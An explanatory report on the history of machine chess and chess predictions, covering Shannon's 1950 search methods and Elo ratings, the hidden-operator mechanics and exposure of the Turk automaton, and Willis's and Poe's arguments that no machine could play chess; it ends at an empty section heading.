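# Predictions about what machines can do: the chess-playing Turk, Turing on computer chess, and the record of AI forecasts

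## How a machine can play chess, and how a prediction about it can be wrong

Chess provides the longest record of what people have believed machines could do. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Turk, a cabinet that seemed to play chess but hid a human player. In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Between those dates, showmen, mathematicians and philosophers disagreed about whether a machine could play chess, when one would play it well, and what it would mean if one did. Many of them were wrong, in different ways. Since the 1950s people have made similar predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) more broadly, including general machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. To judge the chess predictions, a reader needs to know something about how a machine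 chooses a move and how people measure its strength.

### Why chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, listed reasons for choosing chess as a problem for computers. The rules define the allowed moves, and checkmate is an unambiguous goal. The problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. Its squares, pieces and turns are discrete, which suits a digital computer. People also generally suppose that playing chess well requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". In a version for general readers, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Shannon added that a machine's ability can be measured by having it play against a human.

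Shannon granted that computer chess might have no practical importance in itself, but he hoped the techniques would carry over to routing telephone calls, translating languages and designing circuits. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes a long tradition that treated chess as the summit of human intellect and skill at it as a strong sign of general intelligence. The title comes from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 had to justify spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess. He answered that chess was the drosophila of AI, comparing it to the fruit fly from which geneticists had learned so much.

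The Computer History Museum ties the prestige of chess to a Western habit of equating intelligence with logic and problem-solving, which leaves out bodily, emotional and social skills. Someone who shares that habit will expect a great deal to follow once a machine wins at chess.

### The game tree and minimax

In any position, the player to move has a set of legal moves. Each leads to a new position, where the opponent has a set of legal replies, and so on. All the positions reachable in this way make up the game tree. A move by one side is called a ply. Chess players count White's move and Black's reply together as one move, so a 40-move game is 80 plies long.

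Every branch of the tree ends, because players can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In principle, then, a machine could mark each final position as a win, a loss or a draw and work backward to the position on the board. Every chess position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. Shannon observed that if two perfect players sat down to a game, one would resign or they would agree to a draw before the first move.

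For some games a short formula does the same job as the whole tree. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a little binary arithmetic shows who is winning, and the Westinghouse company exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly. Nobody has such a formula for chess, and Shannon doubted that anyone ever would. He proposed an approximate one instead. An evaluation function is a formula that scores a position without searching further, and his illustration, in a more compact notation than his own, was this:

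f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses, and M stands for the legal moves a side has. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, one doubled pawn where Black has none, and 34 legal moves against Black's 31. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.3 = +1.8, which means White is ahead by the value of 1.8 pawns. The weights 0.5 and 0.1 were Shannon's rough guesses. The king's value of 200 is artificial, chosen to be large enough that checkmate outweighs everything else.

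A machine that chose the move with the best immediate score would fall into traps, because it would ignore the opponent's reply. A machine using minimax instead chooses the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent always makes the best reply. For example, suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions from White's side.

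| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | 0 | +5 | −6 | −6 |

Black wants a low score and will choose the lowest number in each row. White therefore compares only the last column and plays A, for +1. Move B offers the best single outcome, winning a queen, but only if Black blunders. (The three lowest scores match an example in Shannon's paper; the other six numbers are made up.) To search deeper, the machine repeats this step from the ends of the tree back to the root, taking the lowest value wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves.

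The method naturally produces sacrifices. Shannon gave a position in which White gives up a rook and then a queen and mates on the third move. A human player may well overlook this combination, but a machine searching three moves deep finds it, because the king's value of 200 far outweighs the lost material.

Programmers later found a way to skip part of the work without changing the answer, called alpha-beta pruning. Move A guarantees White a score of +1. The second reply to B scores −7, which already makes B worse than A, so the machine can skip the third reply. The first reply to C scores 0, so it can skip the other two replies to C as well. The machine scores six positions instead of nine and still plays A. The Computer History Museum reports that alpha-beta pruning could reduce the number of branches at each step from 38 to about six, sometimes to three.

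### Why a machine cannot play the whole game out

Shannon's best-known number is 10^120, his estimate of the number of possible chess games. The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot had counted the legal moves in a large number of master games, and from his data Shannon took about 30 per position as typical. One move by White and one by Black then give 30 × 30, or roughly 10^3, possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves before a player resigns, which gives (10^3)^40, or 10^120, possible games.

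This is a rough estimate of scale, and other reasonable inputs change it. Ensmenger uses 38 legal moves and 84 plies, which gives 38^84; he puts that at roughly 10^134, though it is nearer 10^133. The conclusion holds under any such adjustment. Shannon imagined a machine that examined one variation every millionth of a second, and he wrote that it would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. His figure was generous to the machine, since the division gives about 3 × 10^106 years. In *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, a university lecture on Shannon's paper, Hsu (2025) estimates that modern hardware with up to 100,000 processor cores is about 10^8 times faster than Shannon's imaginary machine, which still leaves some 10^98 years.

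Shannon also considered a dictionary that would list every position with its correct move. Many different games pass through the same position, so there are far fewer positions than games. He estimated roughly 10^43 positions, using a crude formula that assumed all 32 pieces were still on the board and included some illegal arrangements. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp got his figure by drawing two million positions at random and determining, with other people's help, whether each could arise in a real game. Shannon's estimate was therefore low by a factor of nearly 50, which is reasonably close for a one-line calculation. Such a dictionary exists for the end of the game. According to Hsu, a supercomputer had produced complete tables for endings with seven pieces by 2012, and they fill about 150 terabytes.

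A computer that plays chess has to stop searching long before it reaches the end of the game and rely on its evaluation function. The practical question is which parts of the tree to search.

### Full-width and selective search

Shannon described two ways for a machine to search for a move. Type A, now usually called full-width search, examines every legal move to a fixed depth. Type B, selective search, examines only the moves that look promising and follows those further.

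He thought that type A would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about 10^9 positions. At a millionth of a second per position, a speed he called very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes per move. A fixed depth also cuts some variations off in the middle of an exchange. If White takes a queen on the last ply of the search, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to take a queen back. The evaluation is meaningful only in a quiet position, with no exchange under way.

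Strong human players work quite differently. De Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in one typical case the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. Forty-four against a billion is a large gap, and type B was Shannon's attempt to give the machine some of that economy. He proposed two additional tests for the program to apply as it searched:

- The first would ask whether a position was stable. The machine would follow each line for at least two moves and then onward until the captures and checks had died down, with a limit of perhaps ten moves.
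- The second would score how much each move deserved attention. Checks, captures and attacks would score high, and so would developing moves, which bring a piece into play. Defensive moves would score in the middle and everything else low, and the pass mark would rise with depth.

Shannon warned that the second test must not throw out moves that only look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because some of the strongest moves in chess look bad in this way.

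Shannon favoured type B, and he expected a computer using it to play "a fairly strong game, at speeds comparable to human speeds". He did not say when this would happen or predict that a machine would become champion. He thought the machine might well beat its own designer if both had the same time to think, since it would be fast and free of laziness and nerves, but he weighed this against the flexibility, imagination and learning capacity of the human mind. He thought the chief weakness of his design was that it would not learn from its mistakes, and the methods for self-improvement he knew of did not seem very practical to him.

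Shannon was cautious and right about how well machines would play, but his record on the choice between the two approaches is mixed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better search algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A but keep some features of type B. The Computer History Museum's explanation is that rules of thumb for discarding moves occasionally discard a brilliant one, as Shannon had warned. He had also warned against designing the machine's strategy "in our own image", and he wanted it to rely on raw calculation more than people do.

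### Measuring strength: Elo ratings

"Fairly strong" is hard to check. Since 1970 the International Chess Federation, FIDE, has used a numerical scale devised by Arpad Elo. A player's Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and from two ratings one can compute the expected score between the players, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In the form that Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give for American tournaments, the expected score of player A against player B is

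E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Take a player rated 2000 against one rated 1800. The difference is 200, and 200/400 is 0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over ten games the stronger player should score about 7.6 points. The official table of FIDE (2023) gives the same 0.76 for that gap. The 400 in the formula is there for convenience, as course notes from the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explain: American players already treated 200 points as the width of a class, and dividing by 400 makes one class worth an expected score of roughly three quarters.

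An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so a player with an expected score of 0.76 may win fewer than 76% of their games. Six wins, three draws and one loss in ten games come to 7.5 points, close to the predicted 7.6, though the player won only 60% of the games.

After each event, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. Under FIDE's rules, the multiplier is 20 for most players rated below 2400. If the 2000 player loses to the 1800 player, the 2000 player's rating changes by 20 × (0 − 0.76), a loss of about 15 points.

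Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* tested the formula on about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more and found it largely accurate. Its main fault is that it ignores the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points. It also slightly underrates human underdogs. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Ratings for programs that play only one another therefore show which program is best, but placing them on the human scale requires games against people. With such games, a forecaster can predict that a program will reach a certain rating by a certain year, and others can check the prediction.

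### Five kinds of error

A prediction about machines can go wrong in at least five ways. The categories below are this report's own, and the boundaries between them are not always sharp.

An error of observation is a mistake about what a machine can do now. Spectators who believed the Turk's gears chose its moves made this error, and so does anyone who says a machine can't do something it already can.

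People make an error of principle when they wrongly claim that no machine could ever do a task, as some writers did about chess. A single working machine is enough to refute such a claim, but the lack of one doesn't prove it, however long it lasts.

An error of date is a mistake about when a task will be done. Shannon counted translation between languages among the "possible developments in the immediate future", and translation good enough for general use took decades. Such errors can be hard to judge, however. Shannon named no year, and he said in his popular article that the immediate goal was only a rough word-by-word rendering, which is much easier. A dated forecast, which predicts that a stated event will happen by a stated time, leaves less room for argument.

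An error of method is a mistake about what a machine will need in order to do a task. Some programmers made this error when they expected chess strength to come from human knowledge and careful selection of moves. Programs with less built-in knowledge and faster hardware overtook theirs.

The last kind, an error of inference, is being wrong about what else will follow once a machine can do a task. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*). Deep Blue was a successful chess machine, but the Computer History Museum judged that its reliance on brute-force search made it irrelevant to the larger project of general AI.

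One forecast can contain several of these errors. Someone in 1960 might have predicted that by 1970 a program stocked with a grandmaster's knowledge would beat the world champion and then be fit to run a company. The forecast would have been wrong about the date by 27 years, and also wrong about the method and the inference about the company. But the forecaster would have been right to disagree with anyone who said at the time that no machine could ever beat the champion.

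## 1770–1929: chess automata with people inside

In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Habsburg official with a talent for mechanics, watched a Frenchman named Pelletier perform magnetic experiments for the Empress Maria Theresa in Vienna. Kempelen told her he could build something more surprising, and she held him to it. About six months later, in 1770, he presented the Turk at Schönbrunn Palace. It was a life-size figure in Ottoman robes, seated behind a wooden chest with a chessboard on top. Its first opponent, a courtier named Ludwig von Cobenzl, lost quickly, and onlookers reported that the figure usually won within half an hour. It could also complete the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a knight must visit every square exactly once.

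Kempelen seems to have found this success tiresome. He preferred to work on a machine that imitated human speech, told people who asked to see the Turk that it was damaged, and eventually took it apart. In 1781 Emperor Joseph II ordered him to rebuild it for a visit by Grand Duke Paul of Russia, who suggested a tour of Europe. From 1783 Kempelen exhibited it in Paris, London and several German cities. He called the Turk a trifle that seemed marvellous only because the idea was bold and he had chosen his means of illusion well.

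Kempelen died in 1804, and his son sold the Turk to Johann Maelzel, a Bavarian musician and mechanic who later made metronomes. Maelzel sold it to Napoleon's stepson, Eugène de Beauharnais, for 30,000 francs and later bought it back on credit. George Allen, a professor of Greek in Philadelphia, traced its later travels in a history that Fiske printed in *The Book of the First American Chess Congress* (1859). Maelzel showed the Turk in Paris, London and Amsterdam before he sailed for New York, where he opened on 13 April 1826. About a hundred people came on the first evening, and he was soon turning away a hundred a day. He kept touring until he died at sea in 1838. In 1840 John Kearsley Mitchell, a Philadelphia doctor, bought the Turk for $400 through a club whose members, according to the podcast Skeptoid, each paid $5 or $10 and learned the secret. A fire destroyed it on 5 July 1854.

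### Hiding the operator

The Turk depended on a hidden operator, a person who secretly did the work the machine was said to do. *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857) gives the fullest description of the machine's interior. Silas Weir Mitchell, the doctor's son, published it after the fire, drawing on his father's knowledge of the machine.

The chest was 3.5 feet long, 2 feet deep and 2.5 feet high. (Engelsberg Ideas' *The true genius of automata* has slightly larger figures.) It had three doors in front, a long drawer beneath them and small doors at the back. One front door opened onto a narrow compartment that seemed to be full of clockwork. The other two opened onto a wider compartment that held little besides a cushion and some brass instruments. None of this machinery was used to play the game.

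The drawer looked as deep as the chest but extended back only about a foot and a half. Behind it, a trough somewhat more than a foot wide ran the length of the chest. (These measurements add up to more than two feet, so Mitchell must have been wrong about at least one of them.) A low seat ran along the trough on greased iron rails. The operator sat on it with his legs stretched out behind the drawer and could slide from one compartment to the other.

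Mitchell and Allen disagreed about how the exhibitor opened the doors. Mitchell thought that he opened all the front ones at once, with the operator starting in the narrow compartment. Allen objected that this would have spoiled the demonstration. Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, reprinted his correction, which relied on published descriptions of the show. With a few details from other accounts, the routine went like this:

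1. The operator sat in the wide compartment with its doors shut. The exhibitor opened the narrow compartment, walked round to the back, opened a small door there and held up a candle. Spectators in front saw the light through the clockwork and concluded that nobody was behind it.
2. The exhibitor shut the back door, strolled round to the front again and pulled out the drawer. Meanwhile the operator slid into the narrow compartment, behind the dummy clockwork. Two thin doors inside the chest closed together to look like one solid partition.
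3. The exhibitor opened the wide compartment, which now had nobody in it.
4. With the front doors still swinging open, he wheeled the whole chest round to show its back. Kempelen also lifted the figure's robe to reveal more clockwork in its body.
5. He shut everything and wound up the works.

Whenever the spectators could see right through one compartment, the operator was in the other. By the time all the front doors were open at once, the spectators had already looked through the clockwork and had little reason to ask to look again.

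### Playing from inside the chest

Once the doors were shut, the operator started some noisy wheels to mask the sound of rearranging the interior. He swung the partitions and dummy machinery against the outer walls, turning the two compartments into one. Part of the floor lifted over his bent knees and served as a table. He then took down a green cloth lining to expose the underside of the chessboard and a light burning in the hollow of the Turk's body. William Kummer, who had operated the Turk for Mitchell's club, explained in 1859 that the light was a candle. Tubes carried the smoke up through the turban, and candelabra in the exhibition room disguised it.

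To follow the game, the operator watched 64 small iron discs, each hanging on a balanced lever under a numbered square. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets. When the opponent moved a piece, the disc under its old square dropped and swung for some seconds, and the disc under its new square jumped up and stuck. The Turk's own pieces needed no magnets, because the operator knew where he had moved them. He also knew the starting position and repeated every move on a small board of his own, where pegs held the pieces in place, so he needed only the two squares to know which piece had moved. This resolves an objection by some later writers, who doubted that the system could work because a disc showed only that a square was occupied, not which piece stood on it.

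The hidden operator moved the Turk's left arm with a pantograph, a set of jointed rods that copies movements from one end to the other. When he put its steel point in a hole on his own board, the Turk's hand stopped above the matching square on the real board. A slight twist of the handle opened or closed the fingers.

The operator could also communicate with the exhibitor. Mitchell described the remains of a brass dial, numbered from 0 to 9, that could pass messages through the back of the chest. He wrote that Maelzel sometimes just talked to the operator while pretending to adjust the works. According to American Heritage, Maelzel and the operator also had agreed signals for stopping the show if something went wrong.

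Maelzel also used a deception that did not involve the machinery. In New York he offered only endgames from a small collection of prepared positions, and he let the challenger choose a side as long as the Turk moved first. Allen examined the book of positions and found that whichever side moved first won. Maelzel wrote the number of pieces on each side in large numerals so that inexperienced challengers would pick the apparently stronger one. At the first exhibition the challenger took the side with an extra pawn, one step from promotion, and lost in five moves. The Turk then took that same side, moved first and won again. These endgames did not require a strong player inside the machine, and at first the hidden operator was a fairly weak one.

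### The people inside and the famous games

Nobody knows who sat inside the chest in Kempelen's time. Maelzel's operators included some of the best players in Europe, among them Johann Allgaier, William Lewis, Aaron Alexandre, Hyacinthe Boncourt and Jacques Mouret. On a British tour that began in 1819, Mouret gave his opponents a pawn and the first move but won 45 games, lost three and drew two. The first operator in New York was the wife of the man who worked Maelzel's rope-dancing puppets. William Schlumberger, an Alsatian whom Maelzel had known in the chess cafés of Paris, took over later in 1826 and remained until he died of yellow fever in Havana in 1838. Mitchell put Schlumberger's height at more than six feet, while Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote about the Turk in 1836, described him as about medium size with a stoop, so by either account he was neither a child nor a dwarf.

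Many of the stories about famous opponents are much less reliable. The Turk did lose to François-André Philidor, the best player of the day, in Paris in 1783. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Kempelen had asked Philidor beforehand to lose, and Philidor agreed to do so if the machine played well enough to save his reputation, which it did not. This story is hard to check. Philidor reportedly told his son that no other game had tired him so much.

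Benjamin Franklin almost certainly played the Turk in the same year. Kempelen's letter inviting him survives, and his grandson wrote that Franklin was pleased with the performance. Evans wrote that Franklin lost, but Allen had found no record of the result.

Allen placed Napoleon's game at Schönbrunn in 1809. Mitchell had set it in Berlin in 1806 and wrote that Napoleon put a magnet on the board, wrapped a lady's shawl round the Turk, lost three times and swept the pieces away. Allen rejected these details because two careful men who had heard the story from Maelzel separately gave the same plainer version. In another account, Napoleon made an illegal move three times and the Turk cleared the board. It is reasonably safe to say that Napoleon played in 1809 and lost. Mitchell and Evans both reported a game against Frederick the Great, but there is no evidence for it.

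Maelzel claimed that the Turk had lost only three times, once in Paris, once in Boston and once to a Mrs Fisher in Philadelphia, but Mouret alone had lost three games in Britain. Some defeats were deliberate. In Baltimore in 1827, the merchant Robert Gilmor watched Charles Carroll, the last surviving signer of the Declaration of Independence, play a mediocre game against the Turk. Just as the Turk was about to checkmate Carroll, Maelzel stopped to "adjust" the apparatus, and Carroll went on to win.

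### What the spectators believed

Some people mistakenly believed that the machinery itself chose the moves. Mitchell wrote that this was the usual view in the early years. One old lady apparently believed that an evil spirit possessed the figure and hid from it in a window seat. In 1784, the English clergyman Edmund Cartwright heard people say that a weaving machine was impracticable. He replied that weaving could hardly be harder to mechanise than chess, which an automaton in London was already playing. He was wrong about the automaton, because a person inside it chose the moves, but he soon patented a prototype of the power loom.

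Other spectators assumed there was a trick but could not find it. A correspondent of Franklin's wrote in 1782 that he had watched the Turk play twice without discovering its "intelligent director" in or about it. In 1819 an anonymous Oxford graduate thought a wire or catgut might guide the arm. Gilmor, the Baltimore merchant, at first decided Maelzel played himself by touching hidden keys. He could not believe a man was in the chest, because that would be "a contemptible trick" and unworthy of such an ingenious inventor, but he later changed his mind.

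Other people guessed that someone was inside. In 1784 Philip Thicknesse, in London, said it was a child, and the French writer Henri Decremps said it was a dwarf. Sports Illustrated's *It's Your Move Clank Whirr Mister Turk* (1972) mentions another theory, that it was a legless man. These sceptics were right that the machine hid a person, but they could not explain why nobody saw the person when the doors were open.

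Nobody counted how many people held each view. Evans, who still believed in 1939 that no machine could play chess, wrote that most people who saw the Turk took it for a pure machine, but he gave no evidence. Gilmor's diary suggests the opposite, at least for Baltimore in 1827. In May, weeks before anyone exposed the Turk there, he still refused to believe that a man was hidden inside, "notwithstanding the general opinion". By Maelzel's account, which Allen recorded, the Germans wondered and said nothing, the French exclaimed, and the English tried to prove that the Turk could, or could not, be a mere mechanism. In America, a Yankee offered to build him another for five hundred dollars.

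### Who revealed the secret, and when

Joseph Friedrich von Racknitz, a baron in Dresden, published the best early reconstruction of Kempelen's automaton in *Ueber den Schachspieler des Herrn von Kempelen und dessen Nachbildung* (1789). He built his own automaton to show how a person could operate Kempelen's. He put magnets in the chessmen and magnetised needles in hollows under the board, and he gave the hidden player a peg board and lamps. This was so close to the real method that Allen thought it reasonable to suspect that one of Kempelen's operators had revealed it.

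Racknitz did not discover how the operator stayed hidden during the inspection. He wrongly assumed that the operator lay at full length behind the drawer, where, by Allen's estimate, only someone under four feet tall would fit. The mistake persisted. The elder Mitchell, who borrowed Racknitz's book but could not read German, took the plates for drawings of Kempelen's own machine and concluded that Kempelen had used a very small operator who lay behind the drawer. Allen's objection is persuasive, since witnesses described Kempelen opening the doors in the same order as Maelzel did, but it remains an inference.

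Robert Willis, in *An Attempt to Analyse* (1821), came nearer than Racknitz to explaining how the operator hid. But he wrongly supposed that during the game the operator sat up inside the figure and looked out through its waistcoat, and Poe later supposed the same. By 1821 Racknitz, in German, and Willis, in English, had between them published most of the secret, though each had also made a serious error.

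The plainest exposure of the Turk came from two boys in Baltimore, who climbed onto the roof of a shed behind Maelzel's exhibition room at the end of May 1827. The day was very hot, and after the show Maelzel wheeled the chest behind the curtain, opened the shutters and lifted off the top. The boys saw Schlumberger climb out in his shirtsleeves. The *Baltimore Gazette* printed the story on 1 June. The *National Intelligencer* in Washington, then the most respected paper in the country, took it for one of Maelzel's publicity stunts, and other editors were afraid of looking foolish if they repeated it. According to Allen, people had decided that a secret that had puzzled monarchs and mathematicians must be too deep for two boys. Maelzel quietly withdrew the Turk from public shows for a time, but he was touring again in the 1830s. In 1836 the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*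 repeated Poe's remark that an attendant named Schlumberger always disappeared during the game.

| Year | Who | Basis | What they revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Thicknesse, Decremps | Guesswork | Someone is inside; no good account of how |
| 1789 | Racknitz | A working model | How the operator followed the game; the hiding place is wrong |
| 1821 | Willis | Watching the show | Roughly how the operator hid; the way of following the game is wrong |
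| 1827 | Two boys, in the *Baltimore Gazette* | Seeing the operator | A grown man is inside; nothing about the workings |
| 1834 | *Le Magasin pittoresque*, a Paris magazine | Probably Mouret, a former operator | An insider's explanation |
| 1857 | Mitchell | The last owner's knowledge | The mechanism in detail; the order of the doors is wrong |
| 1859 | Allen, Kummer | Research; experience as an operator | The order of the doors; the candle and its smoke |

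Writers date the Turk's exposure differently because they mean different things by "exposure". History of Information's *Von Kempelen "Invents" the Chess-Playing Turk* credits Willis with first revealing the hoax in scientific detail, but he worked it out as a spectator and was partly mistaken. The first explanation from someone who had been inside was almost certainly the French article of 1834. The French chess magazine *Le Palamède* published a fuller version in 1836. Some accounts instead name a Philadelphia newspaper of 1837, but its report was probably the newspaper translation of the *Palamède* article that Allen mentioned. In 1857, Mitchell published the first detailed description of the interior on the authority of someone who had owned and repaired the machine.

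### Ajeeb, Mephisto and the limits of inspection

In 1868 Charles Hooper, a cabinet maker, presented Ajeeb in London, a chess automaton that, like the Turk, hid a human player. Tens of thousands of people watched it play, and its opponents included Theodore Roosevelt and Harry Houdini. Harry Nelson Pillsbury, one of the strongest chess players in the world, operated it from 1898 to 1904. Ajeeb also played checkers, and its operators at that game included Sam Gonotsky, the American champion of 1924, who died in 1929. The Cornhill Magazine's *The Automaton Chess-Player* (1885) describes a chess automaton at the Crystal Palace in London that the writer beat easily, and he found it "tolerably obvious" where the player was hiding.

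Charles Godfrey Gumpel, a maker of artificial limbs, first showed the chess-playing figure Mephisto in London in 1878. A chess master, usually Isidor Gunsberg, controlled it through mechanical and electrical connections from another room rather than from inside the figure. Some recent "automatic" products have also relied on people working remotely.

The Turk's audiences looked for an operator, often in the right place. Kempelen and Maelzel let them see into every compartment, but chose when and in what order to open the doors. They displayed the machinery while it stood still and shut the doors before it moved. Kempelen also encouraged spectators to bring magnets and iron bars up to the chest. The Turk did use magnets, but a magnet beside the board did not disturb them, so the test seemed to rule magnets out. During games, Kempelen drew attention away from the chest by peering into a small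 casket that had no function.

Lifting the top off the chest during a game would have shown whether someone was inside, but the exhibitors never offered to do it. The boys in Baltimore knew less about machines than many people in the hall, but they found out that a person was inside because they saw the chest at a moment Maelzel had not chosen. The same test would not have exposed Mephisto, because its figure was empty even during a game.

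## 1784–1914: arguments that no machine could play, and the first machine that did

In 1784 Edmund Cartwright took the Turk as evidence of what machines could do and concluded that a power loom must be possible. Robert Willis and Edgar Allan Poe later concluded, correctly, that a person was playing the Turk's games, but they reasoned from the false premise that no machine could play chess.

### Willis on the limits of mechanism

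Willis was about 20 when he wrote his pamphlet, and he later became a Cambridge professor known for his work in mechanical engineering. In the pamphlet, he sorted automata into three classes. A simple automaton moves by machinery alone. A compound automaton also moves by machinery, but a person secretly communicates with it and changes what it does. A spurious automaton looks mechanical, but a concealed person controls it entirely.

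He took one sentence to reject the idea that the Turk was a simple automaton. The movements of any mechanism, he wrote, are "necessarily limited and uniform", so only an intellect can adapt to the changing circumstances of a game. He treated this as obvious and did not argue for it.

Willis took more trouble over the compound automaton. Its machinery would have to carry the hand to any of 64 squares, pick up a piece, and sometimes drop a captured piece beside the board before making the move. Willis thought this almost impossible but granted it for the sake of argument. Someone would still have to direct the machinery, and the only candidate was Maelzel, who often stood too far from the chest to pull a wire or use a magnet. Willis therefore ruled out the compound automaton, which left only the spurious one.

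Willis also had physical evidence, which was much better than his premise and should have persuaded even someone who believed that a chess machine was possible. A machine that runs on a spring or a weight needs winding in proportion to the work it does. The Turk sometimes made 63 moves on one winding. (A knight's tour takes 63 moves, so Willis may have been watching one.) At other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, or three, and once after none. The key always seemed to make the same number of turns, so Willis concluded that it drove nothing, except perhaps a ratchet that made the sound of winding.

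An early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, *Automaton*, gives a more modest version of Willis's premise. Its writer had once caught a travelling showman in Scotland with a fake writing figure, and afterwards suspected fraud in any automaton that seemed to vary its motions according to circumstances. That was a sensible rule of thumb for the period, but Willis presented much the same suspicion as a truth about all machines.

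### Poe's argument

Poe saw the Turk in Richmond and published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" in the *Southern Literary Messenger* in April 1836. In the text that Pollin (1997), in *April 1836 (Texts)*, reprinted, Poe compares the Turk with the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage, which was supposed to compute and print tables without human help. His main argument runs as follows:

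1. In arithmetic and algebra the data settle the answer, because each step follows necessarily from the one before.
2. A machine can therefore calculate, since its builder can arrange the parts to go through those steps in order.
3. In chess no move follows necessarily from any other. Different spectators would advise different moves, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on.
4. Even if the machine's own moves were determinate, the "indeterminate will" of the opponent would keep disrupting them.
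5. Calculating and playing chess therefore have nothing in common, and only a mind can be directing the Turk.

Poe thought one could prove this conclusion mathematically, a priori, which means without examining the Turk at all.

Step 3 confuses the rules of chess with a player's method. The rules allow many moves, but a builder can give the machine a further rule that picks one of them. In Shannon's trivial example, the machine numbers the legal moves in some standard order and always plays the first. It would play terribly, but each move would follow from the position as strictly as a total follows from the figures in a sum. Shannon's imaginary dictionary, with a correct move for every position, would be just as determinate and would play perfectly. Spectators might disagree about the best move, but their disagreement wouldn't make the machine's move any less determinate.

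Step 4 fails because the machine does not have to predict the opponent's move. It applies its rule to the position that results, just as a calculating machine works on whatever numbers its owner enters.

Poe's own essay contained a counterexample. A page earlier, he had copied out a description of a clockwork magician built by a M. Maillardet. A spectator chose one of twenty medallions, each inscribed with a question, and put it in a drawer. The figure consulted its book and struck the wall with its wand, and two doors flew open to show a suitable answer. If the drawer was empty, the figure shook its head, and if it held two medallions, the figure answered the lower one. The spectator's choice was as free as any chess player's, and Maillardet had provided a response for every case. Chess has something like 10^44 positions instead of twenty medallions, which is a huge practical difference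 but not the one Poe described.

### Would a true machine always win?

Poe had another argument, which does not depend on free will. The Turk occasionally lost, and he took this as proof that it was not a machine. He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending that principle would let it win a game, and extending it further would let it win every game, and that no inventor would have stopped before then.

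Shannon called this "a clear 'non sequitur'". Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally, and nothing supports that assumption.

Poe wrote only that the difficulty was no greater "as regards the principle". Minimax partly supports him, since a machine that searches three moves ahead uses the same method as one that searches to the end of the game. But his argument requires an inventor who could carry out the extension, and nobody can do that for the full game. Even a perfect machine might not win every game. Shannon noted that master games suggest the starting position is a draw, in which case an opponent who made no mistakes could always avoid losing.

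Some of Poe's observations were good evidence that a person was hidden inside the Turk. He noticed that it rolled its eyes and shook its head only when the next move was obvious, and he suggested that in hard positions the person inside was too busy to work the levers. But he also argued that a true machine would move at regular intervals, which is wrong because a machine may need more steps for one position than for another.

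Poe's most elaborate observation is hard to believe as he reported it. The challenger sat at a separate board, and Maelzel copied the moves between the two boards. Poe wrote that if the challenger took back a move just as the Turk's shoulder began to stir, the arm stayed still, although Maelzel had his back turned and had changed nothing on the Turk's board. He concluded that the hidden person could see the challenger's board. But the real operator sat under the Turk's own board and followed the game from the iron discs there, so he could not have seen the challenger's board. Perhaps Maelzel signalled to him, or perhaps Poe was mistaken.

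### How a false premise led to a true conclusion

Willis and Poe both argued that no machine can play chess, that the Turk played chess, and that the Turk was therefore not merely a machine. The reasoning is valid, but the premise that no machine can play chess is false. The conclusion is still true, because nobody at the time had built a machine that could.

The skeptics could have inferred a hidden operator just as well from the premise that nobody alive could build a chess-playing machine. That premise concerned only the engineering of the day and could have been revised as engineering improved. They claimed instead that no machine could ever play, which was an error of principle.

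The discovery of an operator did not support the sceptics' premise that no machine could play chess, because anyone who thought such machines were possible but not yet built would also have expected to find a man in the box. Sceptics who were right about this fraud can easily get too much credit, as if they had been right about machines in general. Evans still held the premise in 1939, 25 years after a machine had played an endgame in Paris.

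### Babbage and games of skill

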